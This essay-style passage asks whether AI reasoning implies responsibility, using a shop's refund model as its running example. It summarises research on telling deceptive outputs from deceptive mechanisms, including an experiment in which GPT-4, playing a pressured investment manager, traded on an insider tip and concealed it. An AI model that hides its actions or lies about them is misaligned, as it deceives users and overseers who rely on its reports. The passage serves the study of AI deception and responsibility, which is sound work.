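People once had little need to separate the question of whether something acts for a reason from the question of whether it is responsible for what it does. The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* points out that before language models, anything that could explain its reasoning could also be held to account for it. If a shop's model takes a customer's illness into account when deciding on a refund, it could be acting for a reason even if only the shop can answer for the decision.

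### Whose reason is it?

The customer might still wonder where the model's reason came from. It could have come from the shop's instructions or from training, or it could belong to a character the shop has asked the model to play. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, examines a similar problem in deception research, where researchers can't tell from behaviour alone what objective is behind it or whether that objective is the model's.

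Shkolnikov begins with a machine that tosses two coins, one to decide whether to trade shares on inside information and the other to decide whether to admit doing so. A quarter of the time, it trades and then denies it. The coin toss produces that denial regardless of whether it would mislead anyone, even though it looks like deceit. Comparing two falsehoods would give better evidence. A false denial protects the machine's profits if it has traded, while a false confession gains it nothing if it hasn't. If a system favoured false denials but not false confessions, that would be some evidence that the benefit of misleading people affected what it said.

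In another of Shkolnikov's examples, a user tells a model to secretly choose a number between 1 and 10, and it replies "DONE". If the temperature is zero until the user asks for the number and is then raised, the model may answer 7 in one run and 3 in another. Since every run was identical up to the question, the model can't have chosen different numbers beforehand. Shkolnikov warns against treating such an answer, or a later explanation of a choice, as a report of something already settled.

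The 30 refusals raise the same difficulty. If the model decides with a single token and gives "Yes" a probability of 70 per cent, its scores favour a refund in every run, including those that end in refusal. If it then writes "because the deadline is firm", it is explaining an outcome that its scores made less likely and that a random draw produced. It would be hard to call the model the author of that refusal. The answer is less clear when the model reasons in writing first, because its reasoning may have shifted the scores towards refusal before the deciding token.

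Even a system that misleads people because doing so is useful may not have originated the strategy. Shkolnikov compares such a system to a person reading out a misleading script that someone else wrote. In one experiment, GPT-4 played an investment manager under pressure to make money, traded on an insider's tip and concealed it. Nobody had told it to lie, but the prompt had supplied the role, the pressure and the opportunity. On Shkolnikov's view, the experiment shows that GPT-4 can work out what such a character would do, but not that it had a deceptive aim of its own.

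An experimenter can partly separate these sources. Suppose the shop's system prompt tells the model to play Rosa, a soft-hearted assistant. The experimenter could replace Rosa with a strict character, or with no character, and repeat the removal test each time. If the hospital stay raised the refund rate by 50 points for Rosa and hardly at all otherwise, the leniency would belong to the role. If it raised the rate by about as much in every case, training would be the more likely source. A developer could check this by testing versions of the model saved at different stages of training. But no such test would show that some of the leniency came from neither the prompt nor training and belonged to the model alone.

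People's reasons also come from outside influences. A clerk may be lenient because her grandmother brought her up to be kind, or because her manager told her to be, and a person raised without any influence would have no reasons at all. Porter, following Dennett, argues that values can be an agent's own wherever they came from, as long as the agent can reason with them and act on them coherently. This seems right as far as it goes, since if an outside origin disqualified a reason, it would disqualify every human reason too.

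Fischer and Ravizza require that the mechanism behind an act be the agent's own. Coherence alone would not satisfy them, since someone could in principle implant a coherent set of values overnight. People may make inherited values their own by examining them over time. The clerk may come to think that her grandmother was too soft, decide to be stricter, and still be stricter next month. A model can also examine its leniency if asked, and may conclude that it has been too generous, but the next run will start out as lenient as before unless someone saves that conclusion. The developer could make the change last by training the model on its revised conclusions, but the developer would then be choosing which ones to keep.
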